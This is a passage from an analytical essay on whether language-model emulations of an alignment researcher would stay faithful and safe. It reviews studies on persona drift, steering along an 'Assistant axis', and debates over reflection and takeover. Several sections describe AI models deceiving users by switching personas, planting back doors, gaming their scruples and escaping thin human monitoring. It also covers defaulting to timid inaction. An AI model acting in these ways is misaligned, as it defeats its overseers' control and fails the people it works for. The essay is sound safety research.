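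Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent cautious through its expectations instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, and a trusted mentor takes over whenever its expected reward drops too low. They proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own pursuit of reward never causes a simply described event before a mentor has caused it. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required, and the agent, like the ideal imitator, cannot be computed exactly.

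Both methods also block good surprises. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. The first answered that rewards carry over further, since a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without following every step that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman". For Alice's emulation, the penalty would be highest on the steps she would never have thought of, which are the steps a developer hopes to get by training for results.

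## How language models that imitate people behave in unfamiliar situations

The existing systems most like an emulated researcher are language models that answer as a particular person or play an invented character through long conversations. Experiments on them give some idea of how much of a person an imitation captures, and what behavior it reverts to when the questions or the setting change.

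### Imitating a thousand ordinary people

The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which imitated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. To imitate someone, the researchers put that person's interview and survey answers into the instructions of a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study), leaving out the answers it had to predict. Two weeks later the participants did everything again, which shows how consistent people's own answers are.

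| | Always giving the typical answer | Model told only demographic facts | Model given interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, agreement | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The survey score of 72.8 percent is close to people's own consistency of 79.5 percent, but always giving the most common answer already scores 59.3 percent. Using the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

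In economic games, two-hour interviews about people's lives did not help the model predict their choices, even though those choices were consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between each person's choices and their choices two weeks later. The imitations also stayed closer than people do to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people say they value but not how they act when money or reputation is involved.

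The games were the part of the study least like the source data, and they also had real stakes, so we can't tell which difference caused the failure. Either would be a problem for an emulation built on what Alice says about herself. Ten years of her decisions should be a better source, provided some of them required her to give something up. More interviewing would probably not help much, because when the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript, agreement on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

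### New questions for old twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such imitations, often called digital twins, on a much wider range of new questions. Each twin imitated a person who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins.

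Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The model given no information therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers.

The personal data helped somewhat to tell people apart. Across participants, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, against 0.15 with demographic facts alone and 0.08 with no information about the person. Correlation can rise without a gain in accuracy. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, a model that predicts 3 for both is off by one each time. A twin that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one each time, but ranks the two people correctly.

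The twins' errors were mostly towards the answers of the generic, uninformed model. On average, their answers were closer to that model's than to those of the people they imitated, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were worse at telling people apart where one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to favour that answer. They were also too accurate, correctly answering factual questions that their originals got wrong.

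Famous experiments made the twins seem better at imitating people than they were. People tend to keep an option that has been preselected for them, and the twins showed this habit strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the twins had probably learned the classic result from their training text. A developer who tests Alice's emulation on well-known ethical dilemmas could be misled in the same way.

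Park and colleagues found less of this drift towards generic answers. Their best imitations agreed with the person on 73 percent of survey items and with an uninformed model on 64 percent. Their model was newer, but their test questions also resembled the material they had given it, and that resemblance may explain the difference between the studies better than progress in models does. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got modest results with all of them.

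Personality questionnaires show much the same problem. Most people score near the average, so an imitation that always guesses the average makes small errors without having learned anything about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore checked people with unusually low or high scores separately, and found that many models' predictions stayed close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. *TwinVoice* (2025) found that models were relatively good at reproducing a person's vocabulary and opinions, but weaker at matching tone and recalling details about the person.

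Few of the people imitated in these studies are researchers. *MirrorMind* (2025) does imitate individual scientists, by storing passages from their papers, summaries of how their interests changed, and a map of the concepts and methods they favour. Its tests cover how a scientist reasons and what that scientist might study next, but not whether the imitation would report an error in the scientist's own published work, which a developer would want to know about Alice's imitation.

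### Whose character the model takes on

A model that has too little information about Alice still has to write as some character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory of which character that is. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate the many real and fictional characters in a huge body of text by learning to predict that text. Post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this theory, one can predict most of what a chatbot does by asking what the Assistant would do.

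The theory explains some odd results. For example, training a model on insecure code can make it broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues reason that training favours the sort of character that would produce the examples, and someone who slips security holes into a colleague's program is probably malicious. The broader harm doesn't appear when the user in the same examples asks for insecure code, because a helpful person might well comply.

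Researchers have also found evidence inside the models. Patterns of activity that represent secrecy or flattery in ordinary text about people also make the Assistant secretive or flattering when researchers activate them. Chatbots also sometimes talk as if they were human. One Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer.

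If the theory is right, it is partly good news for emulation. A model that learns from Alice's record of correcting her own papers and rerunning suspicious results should infer that she is honest, and then write as an honest person would in situations the record leaves out. But it would be inferring a type of person, so Alice's particular blind spots and the pressures she resists could get lost, much as the twins' originals got lost in the average.

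The theory also suggests that removing context from a good record of a person can make it misleading. Red-teaming is part of Alice's job, so her files contain hundreds of prompts that she wrote to make models misbehave. If a developer trained a model on these prompts without the assignments that explain them, the model might learn that Alice is malicious.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character is the only part of the system with goals. On one view, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and is only playing the Assistant. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals.

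They also describe a possibility in between, where a simple mechanism chooses which character speaks. Suppose a model can simulate one person whose knowledge ends in 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the 2020 person whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither simulated person lies. An emulation of Alice could similarly answer awkward questions as a version of her who never saw the awkward result. Checking whether each answer fits her character would not reveal the problem.

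One experiment shows that a chatbot's preferences can affect what it writes for speakers other than the Assistant. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between an easy probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The coin landed on the side for the probability problem 88 percent of the time and on the side for the poisoning script 1 percent of the time. Over many such pairs, the same model before post-training usually gave about even odds. Marks and colleagues think that several of the rival views can explain this. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason to expect that an emulation built on a chatbot will make some of the chatbot's choices when it writes as Alice.

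Proponents of the persona theory think it could become less useful as post-training grows, especially if developers train AI for extremely novel settings, such as directly running hundreds of factories, though they noticed no weakening during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is incomplete even for current systems and that relying on it for superintelligence is risky. For emulations, the specific worry is work unlike anything in human text, because a human character would be least able to guide the model there and Alice's record contains no examples of such work.

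### Measuring distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure when a model is leaving its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and for its ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary Assistant, and a reply's position along it indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

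Other AI systems then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of subject. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when users pressed them to reflect on themselves, asked what their existence feels like, disclosed emotional distress, or requested writing in a particular author's voice.

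The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what it has just read. This is a reason to check what reaches an emulation, since a single message about its own nature might shift its position after weeks of uneventful work. But the latest message also reflects everything that came before it, so the result doesn't show that history is unimportant.

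Moving away from the Assistant role made harmful replies more likely, though not inevitable. Researchers used 2,750 openings to put a model into various roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Distance from the Assistant correlated with harmful replies at about 0.4 to 0.5. Models close to the Assistant very rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended on the role. For example, a demon complied more often than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

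To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis. If h is the model's activity at some layer, v the direction of the axis and τ the floor, they replace h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along v. Above the floor nothing changes. Below it, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the model back up to τ. They applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to do harm. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which helped to run the project, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its own summary.

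The floor also helped in longer conversations where nobody was trying to cause harm. Llama drifted into acting as the romantic partner of a distressed simulated user and encouraged the user when they hinted at suicide. It did not encourage them when the researchers replayed the same messages with the floor in place.

A developer couldn't apply this unchanged to Alice's emulation, because the floor keeps a model close to the Assistant rather than to Alice. The developer could try to find an Alice axis by comparing the model's activity when it acts as she did with its activity when it acts as other researchers would. This might be difficult, because researchers and reviewers already lie near the Assistant's end, and models told to play such roles usually still described themselves as AI systems. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it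 said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. An emulation pushed away from the Assistant might likewise act as a plausible researcher who isn't Alice.

### Long working sessions

A fifteen-turn conversation is much shorter than a researcher's week. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions of work with AI agents, most of them on software. They copied the state of a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equal length of filler text. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how much it sounded like the reserved assistant the developer had trained.

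In a test using one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might say it prefers Python. The change appeared early, didn't keep growing, and persisted after the software condensed the session so far into a summary. Shuffled text from real sessions had a comparable effect, which suggests that the cause is being in the middle of real work rather than any particular history. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

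The size of the effect is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for one model dropped by an average of 0.165 points, but five judging models gave conflicting results on whether there was any drop. The questions also tested manner more than conduct, and an emulation that becomes chattier after a morning of debugging may still report its mistakes.

Even so, the later snapshots looked no worse than the early ones, which is some evidence against the worry that small errors build on one another. But human users wrote 12,210 messages across these sessions and could steer the agent back to the task. An emulation working at high speed would get much less of this correction.

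Models left to talk to themselves seem to fare worse. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. It also cites Baltaji and colleagues (2024), who found that telling agents to debate made their characters less stable. The models in both studies are old, but a team of emulated Alices reviewing one another's work would be in a rather similar situation.

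How the developer installs the character also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident involving an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with the persona of "Paul". When the text that anchored the persona went missing, the underlying model's identity could resurface. In some runs the agent had apparently gone back to behaving as Paul, but when asked who was speaking, it said it was Claude.

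Models seem to stay in character better when they are trained on a person's data than when they are only given instructions. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic meetings and used a classifier to predict which participant each line was meant to imitate. Between early and late turns, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only instructions and 0.080 for models trained on the speakers' data. Training reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. An emulation trained on Alice's record should therefore imitate her consistently for longer than a chatbot given only her notes.

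### Describing a character and acting on it

Evidence from language models suggests that interviewing an emulation is a poor way to predict how it will behave at work. It might say that it never deletes raw data and always asks before an irreversible step, then do otherwise. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tasks on which the same traits should show. The models described themselves consistently, but small and medium-sized ones matched the expected behaviour about as often as chance, and the largest did so only sporadically. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-ratings with the advice they gave in short practical scenarios. For several traits, a higher self-rating went with less of the behaviour.

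Reading an emulation's reasoning is a better check but can also mislead. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents that played poker. Their moves almost always matched their stated conclusions, but those conclusions did not reliably follow from their reasoning. The paper conjectures that in richer settings an agent could describe its character faithfully while its actions move towards a generic, cautious default.

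In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in fiction. They stopped 40 stories partway through, turned the characters into personas, and had six models continue the stories. At each of 3,846 decisions, they reran the same model without the character's personality, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. A judge rated how hard the character pushed in each choice, from giving way, to pressing on, to crossing a line by force or deception.

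In interviews throughout the story, the model seemed fully in character. But even without the personality, the model made a choice the character would accept in three out of four decisions, and the personality demonstrably changed the choice in fewer than one in five. How well a character did in its interviews did not predict how much its personality affected its choices.

On about one decision in six, the models also defaulted to waiting where the character would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 replayed stories ended with somebody achieving a goal, and the most common ending was a standstill. But when a personality called for unacceptable behavior, five of the six models mostly followed it.

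Caution can be a harmful fault in an emulated researcher, because some of Alice's most valuable acts involve pressing an objection. She has told a senior colleague that his result was wrong, and she has kept objecting to a release after everyone else wanted to move on. An emulation that has her opinions but a chatbot's reluctance to make trouble would write a note about its concerns and then let the release go ahead.

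An emulation can also be too capable to be faithful. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) found that staying in character is largely independent of skill at the task. A model playing a primary-school pupil may solve a problem with formal algebra, and a model shopping for a described person may shop competently but buy things that person would never want. If Alice is cautious partly because she knows she often makes mistakes in long proofs, a model that rarely makes them may not reproduce her caution.

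### Testing a copy of one researcher

A developer could easily adapt these methods to Alice. Suppose the developer sets aside 100 difficult decisions from her record. Once she has forgotten the details, Alice makes the decisions again and reaches the same answer on 95. Her emulation matches her original answers on 91, and the same underlying model, told only to act as a careful alignment researcher, matches them on 90. Although the emulation is nearly as consistent with Alice's answers as she is, using her record would have closed only a fifth of the gap between a generic researcher and Alice.

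The decisions worth collecting are those on which Alice and the generic researcher differ, and there may not be many. The developer should also test kinds of decision that are missing from the training data. Park and colleagues would have rated their imitations much more highly if they had left out the games.

Alice is in some ways easier to imitate than the people in these studies. Her record is thousands of times longer than a two-hour interview and consists largely of things she did. Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education. But her case is also harder in some ways, because none of these experiments resembles giving an imitation control of a computing cluster for a month, and the largest real stakes any participant faced were small sums of money. The results also provide very little evidence about a brain emulation, which would have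 no generic chatbot underneath to fall back on.

For an emulation of Alice built on a language model, falling back on acting like a generic, cautious assistant may often be safer than guessing wildly at what she would do. But Alice's history of good conduct is no reason to trust that assistant, so for the decisions it makes, the developer has to rely on the same training and evaluations as for any other AI system.

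## Whether research on superhuman AI forces emulations into new situations

All these limits and tests assume that an emulation can do something worthwhile on familiar ground. Some alignment researchers doubt that it can, at least for the problem that worries them most, which is aligning systems more capable than any human. Their argument goes like this:

1. Aligning such systems will take insights that nobody has had yet.
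2. To reach those insights, an emulation has to think its way well beyond its record.
3. Far from its record, there is more reason to expect that it will still be competent than that it will still behave well.
4. So an emulation that makes real progress may be dangerous, and one that stays on familiar ground may be no use.

The third step depends on a difference in feedback. If Alice's emulation misunderstands a new kind of network, it can correct itself because its predictions come out wrong, but its predictions may be just as good as before if it becomes slightly less honest than she is.

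### What Soares thinks the research requires

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gives the fullest version of this argument. Karnofsky chose a training method that he considered simple and fairly safe. A developer makes a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, which both men assume is large enough to stand in for today's best alignment researchers. The developer then uses about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to train it to act exactly as Alice would, without rewarding it for results. If this method had a 10 percent chance or less of producing a safe and powerful system, Karnofsky would conclude that humanity couldn't count on luck and needed major advances, for example in understanding the inner workings of models. At 20 percent or more, he would think that several more realistic methods also had a reasonable chance.

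Soares's argument starts with a shallow imitator that could analyse 1,000 neurons the way a team had analysed ten, but would then have no instructions for what to do with the observations. Soares thinks a good researcher at that point works out how the observations fit into the whole problem, learns things that will be useful whatever comes next, and looks for obstacles to remove. These habits help with almost any goal, as do gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. People show these habits constantly, so a model that learns to predict people should pick them up early.

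When a stuck researcher steps back, she also reflects on what she is trying to do and why. Soares thinks it is hard to separate changing a research agenda to fit one's aims from changing the aims themselves. He is describing how people ordinarily change when they develop new concepts, and doesn't assume that the emulation rewrites its own code. After many such steps, small errors of reflection could leave the emulation with aims that Alice would not share. The developer couldn't turn this reflection off, because the research depends on it.

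On this view, restraint is much harder to learn, because Alice's ordinary circumstances seldom test hers. An emulation that pursues a goal clumsily will notice that it is making no progress, but it gets no similar signal when it misapplies her scruples. Scruples also get in the way of goals, so a capable system always has a reason to find ways to follow their letter while ignoring their spirit.

Soares gave an example that he called blatant and implausible. A model that is slightly bad at philosophy, as many people are, might conclude that Alice is selfish at heart and would put a back door into the AI she is supposed to be making safe. A lot of her recorded behaviour would be consistent with this conclusion.

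### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky accepted that all this could happen, but questioned both parts. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough for restraint, because the emulation only has to refuse obviously dreadful things, such as releasing a bioweapon, and doesn't need to want a wonderful future. He also thought research might need much less reflection than Soares supposed. He could imagine a system that does alignment research as well as anyone could want while being dumb in many ways and never seriously reconsidering its aims. He suspected this second disagreement was the more important one. If research did require so much reflection and ambition, he would find robust restraint much less plausible.

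Neither man could offer much evidence that an outsider can check. Soares traced his confidence of about 85 percent to a game he had played against himself. One player, the pessimist, proposes a way for the emulation to go wrong at work, and the other names a situation in training that would have corrected it. The pessimist then proposes a subtler failure, or some other lesson the model could have learned from the same data, and so on. Soares expected the pessimist to win, but admitted that the game is hard to score because every move is made up. Karnofsky thought someone who worked through the question in much more detail might reasonably become about 70 percent confident in Soares's view. He wasn't convinced that Soares had worked through it as well as Soares believed, and he had a different picture of how creative work happens.

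A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case, but leaned towards Soares on how much goal pursuit research needs, because even purely mental work involves planning how to think about a problem and checking whether one's methods work. The reviewer's own work on alignment had also led to a lot of reflection about values. The reviewer thought Karnofsky's hopes depend on the imitation being rather poor. The reviewer could imagine circumstances in which it would be right to build nanobots that take over the world, though none had ever come up. A very good copy would build them in those circumstances, and a slightly faulty one might misjudge whether it was in them. Any imitation good enough to be useful might therefore be too good to be safe.

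That dilemma seems too stark for an emulation with restricted access. Whatever Alice's emulation concludes about nanobots, it can do little about them with an ordinary computing account and a colleague who must approve anything irreversible. The original thought experiment has no such restrictions, and it also gives the model the demanding task of solving the alignment problem mostly on its own.

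In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes aiming first for AI systems that safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. These systems would then help align more capable successors, and people could keep checking their work. If human researchers could eventually align a superintelligence alone, much faster researchers of the same ability should get there sooner, without needing any insight beyond human reach. But copies of Alice at her own level won't solve the problem if it is too hard for people at any speed.

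The weakness of moving in small steps is that each generation's safety depends on the previous generation's verdict. If each verdict has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that the first ten are all right is only about 60 percent.

### Wentworth's limited number of bits

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tried to quantify how much imitating researchers can help. He considers simulating alignment researchers easily the best of the simple ideas for aligning AI, because it should do no worse than the researchers would have done themselves. But he argues that it can improve humanity's chances only by a limited number of bits, where an outcome with probability p requires log₂(1/p) bits of improvement. If a language model, based on its training data, assigns humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, survival requires 5 bits of improvement. If the chance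 is one in a million, it requires about 20.

His example is asking a language model for one of his own future posts. When he wrote, a post from 2025 was the safer request, because the model had to generalise only slightly beyond its training data. A post from 2050 might contain much more that was new, but a model good enough to produce it might also predict that AI will have taken over by then and produce what that AI would write, which is the danger already described for conditioning. The model has to generalise far enough to be useful but not so far that it predicts a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two points are.

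Specifying a world in which AI never takes over doesn't help much either. If the chance of such a world is one in a million, most such worlds have very odd histories, such as a nuclear war, an asteroid or an intervention by aliens. Hardly any contain researchers working quietly at their desks. Wentworth also doubts that a prompt could pick out the few that do, since people in our world wrote all of the model's training data. At best, that data includes our guesses about what researchers in a safer world would write.

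One of several people who replied to this pointed out that an unlikely world need not be a strange one. If each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, any particular sequence of twenty days has a probability of about one in a million, yet nobody would find it odd. The commenter imagined specifying weather that affects turnout in key elections, so that politicians who want tight regulation of AI win. This would make the world safer without requiring the model to predict any brilliant new research. The commenter also saw a flaw in the idea, because convenient patterns suggest that somebody arranged them. Ten tossed coins would all land heads only once in 1,024 times, so if you find ten coins lying heads up on a table, someone probably put them that way.

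The reply is still a good reason not to measure in bits how unfamiliar Alice's situation is. It is extremely improbable that a particular set of five colleagues will all be ill in the same week, but Alice would know how to behave if they were. Owning the only key to a powerful AI might be quite probable for an emulation and still be quite unlike anything she has known.

Another commenter argued that thousands of copies of today's best researchers, working in parallel, would help enormously even if none of them were decades ahead. Suppose an ordinary month of Alice's work has a 1 in 32 chance of producing some result. If 32 copies each work for a month and their chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and no copy has to work in an unusual way. A thousand attempts are worth roughly 10 bits. This works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.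 That is easy for a formal proof, but when the product is an argument that a new system is safe, the attempt that looks best out of a thousand may be wrong and merely persuasive. Copies that think alike will also fail together, and some discoveries build on one another, so they can't be made in parallel.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes another way to get better work out of ordinary thinking, which is to average several answers. People's answers vary a good deal from one occasion to the next, so the average tends to be better than a single answer. If Alice's emulation misjudges one result in ten by chance, the majority of three independent judgements is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. Averaging doesn't correct her blind spots, because all three judgements would share them.

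Wentworth makes an exception for full simulation, such as a brain emulation in a stable place to work, because it doesn't require predicting what the future will look like. So the main question for Alice's brain emulation is the one Soares raised, about where its own thinking would take it.

### Whether an imitation can keep learning

A policy learned from Alice's behaviour might capture what she knows and how she works today, but fail for the more mundane reason that it misses how she gets better at things over months and years.

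In one online debate about this, a critic of imitation used the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The critic proposed saving every version of it from beginner to grandmaster and training an ordinary network on the series. The critic was sure that this network could not continue the series up to the far higher level that AlphaZero reaches by playing millions more games, unless the network's own weights kept changing. The other side replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn as well. On that view, the imitation faces much the same obstacles as any AI system that has to keep learning after training, and developers need to solve those anyway.

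If the critic is right, the developer could give Alice's emulation a separate way to learn from its work, but then her record would no longer be the only thing shaping its character. The critic imagined a Pac-Man player trained on people who were always kind to the ghosts. If it kept learning from its score, it would soon stop being kind. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on novel situations describes a similar danger for emulations trained on results. A brain emulation whose connections changed exactly as Alice's do would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to build one.

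### New content and new circumstances

All research involves things the researcher has never seen. Alice has encountered new architectures, new kinds of failure and new mathematics every year, and she has still reported her mistakes. Her good conduct is more likely to depend on the circumstances of her choices, such as what is at stake and who is trying to influence her. The objection is therefore much more serious if research on superhuman systems changes those circumstances as well as the subject matter.

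| What is new | Example for Alice's emulation | Whether the research makes it unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A network that works in an unfamiliar way | Yes, all the time |
| Stakes | A verdict on whether a superhuman system is safe | For somebody, but not in most tasks |
| Powers | Control over training runs or other AI systems | Rarely |
| Self-knowledge | Learning that it is software | Not strictly, but hiding it is hard |
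| Manipulation | Persuasive text from a system abler than any human | Eventually, for somebody |

Soares could object that content and circumstances can't be fully separated, because new ideas change the people who have them. That is true of some ideas. Alice's values might change if she spent a year asking what an AI ought to value, but probably not if she spent it tracing circuits in a network. This suggests that the risk of reflection comes mainly from a few kinds of alignment research, which matters when choosing her emulation's tasks.

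In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains why those kinds are difficult. We learn a concept such as honesty or harm from a limited range of cases and then have to decide how it applies to others. For example, people disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to such a case, but we may still care very much that an AI does it in a way we would endorse.

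A faithful emulation has an advantage here because it would extend concepts as Alice does. Other people may extend them differently, and a policy that has learned only her published opinions may not capture how she reaches them.

Carlsmith also thinks philosophy matters less for safety than many people in the field suppose. It takes very little philosophy to recognise that the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are wrong. What makes a case puzzling often also makes it less important. For example, someone who values life may not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer counts as alive. An AI can also often just ask when it is unsure.

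The stakes are harder to keep familiar. Alice has always believed that her field matters enormously, so she is used to high stakes in general, but she has never made the finding that decides whether a superhuman system goes into use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two judgements that such a decision requires. Researchers can't give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge what safer tests imply. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

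Combining sound studies can still produce a badly wrong conclusion, because tests that rest on the same false assumption can all miss a dangerous system, just as copies of Alice can all overlook the same bug. Alice has weighed combined evidence on a small scale when refereeing papers or advising release committees, but someone could usually correct her later. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists could safely believe in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, because later experiments corrected the mistake. After a mistaken verdict on a superhuman system, nobody may be able to correct it.

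Giving this judgement to people keeps the emulation in familiar situations, but it doesn't make the judgement easier, because the people would also be facing it for the first time.

The emulation needs few new powers to do research on superhuman systems. The research may require a great deal of computing, but others can start the large runs, hold the passwords and decide what to release. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI has to behave safely only on the inputs and tasks it actually gets, not in every conceivable situation. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough to use even though they can fail on specially altered pictures that would fool no human. His argument suggests that withholding power helps, because each option the developer closes off leaves one fewer case in which the emulation has to restrain itself.

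Carlsmith was replying to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to have so many easy ways to take over that closing off some of them will make little difference. This worry is serious for a superintelligence but weaker for a copy of Alice with her ordinary abilities.

Opponents also argue that nobody can safely test whether an AI would seize power if it had a real chance. *Can we safely automate alignment research* replies that we often make confident predictions about untested cases. For example, Carlsmith can be sure, before he hands a man called Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. The comparison supports giving Alice's emulation a slightly larger computing account. It gives less support for handing the emulation control of something like an army, because our confidence about Bob rests on knowing how the many people who have knives usually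 behave.

Alignment research makes it harder to hide from an emulation what it is, but this doesn't matter if the developer has already told it the truth. Carlsmith also considers the objection that alignment research makes AI systems think about dangerous subjects such as human psychology and computer security. He agrees that narrower research would be safer in this respect, but notes that models trained on internet text have already read about these subjects. Alice has also read about them.

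Manipulation is the hardest of these to avoid. Carlsmith singles it out as urgent because the advanced AI systems that help with further alignment research will already be able to manipulate the people they work with. Such a system may be able to predict how someone will respond to each phrasing of a question. If so, whatever it says will influence them, and to a greater degree than any teacher or advertiser ever has. It can't always ask them which kinds of influence they would accept, because the wording of that question also shapes the answer. There may also be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated to explain.

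The filter on tasks can keep most of this away from Alice's emulation. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow. If a proof checker can't determine whether such an argument is correct, somebody would eventually have to trust the stronger system's argument or do without it, and an accurate copy of Alice would be no better able to decide than she is.

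### What researchers already face in 2026

The situations Alice could plausibly face have changed a great deal since Karnofsky and Soares's exchange. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures the companies have published. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of a human researcher. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

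Directing agents is becoming normal elsewhere too, though more slowly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code on their own. In a separate study of its coding agent, Anthropic found that people usually decide what to build and the agent decides how. Experts in the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily when something went wrong.

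A researcher in 2026 may therefore spend the morning instructing a team of agents and the afternoon studying a model that is better at mathematics than anyone in the building. If Alice keeps recording her work through this period, her record will include what she does when an agent gives her a result that she couldn't have found and can't fully check. A record that stopped in 2022 would contain no such cases. The developer no longer has to guess what someone like her would do in them.

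Some of the new experience isn't worth copying, because humans can badly handle situations that are plausible for them to face. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity each week, and that people read about 50 of them. They also quote a company's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. If Alice has started doing this, her emulation will learn to do it too.

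The range of plausible situations could shrink again. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If people stop making the important decisions in AI research, their records will gain no new examples of good decisions. By then, an emulation of Alice might be doing a job that Alice herself no longer does.

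Competition pushes in the same direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found its agents' sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for people. Removing that wait would make the sessions up to five times as fast, but an emulation that has to consult the living Alice would still spend some time waiting.

### Research that imitates nobody

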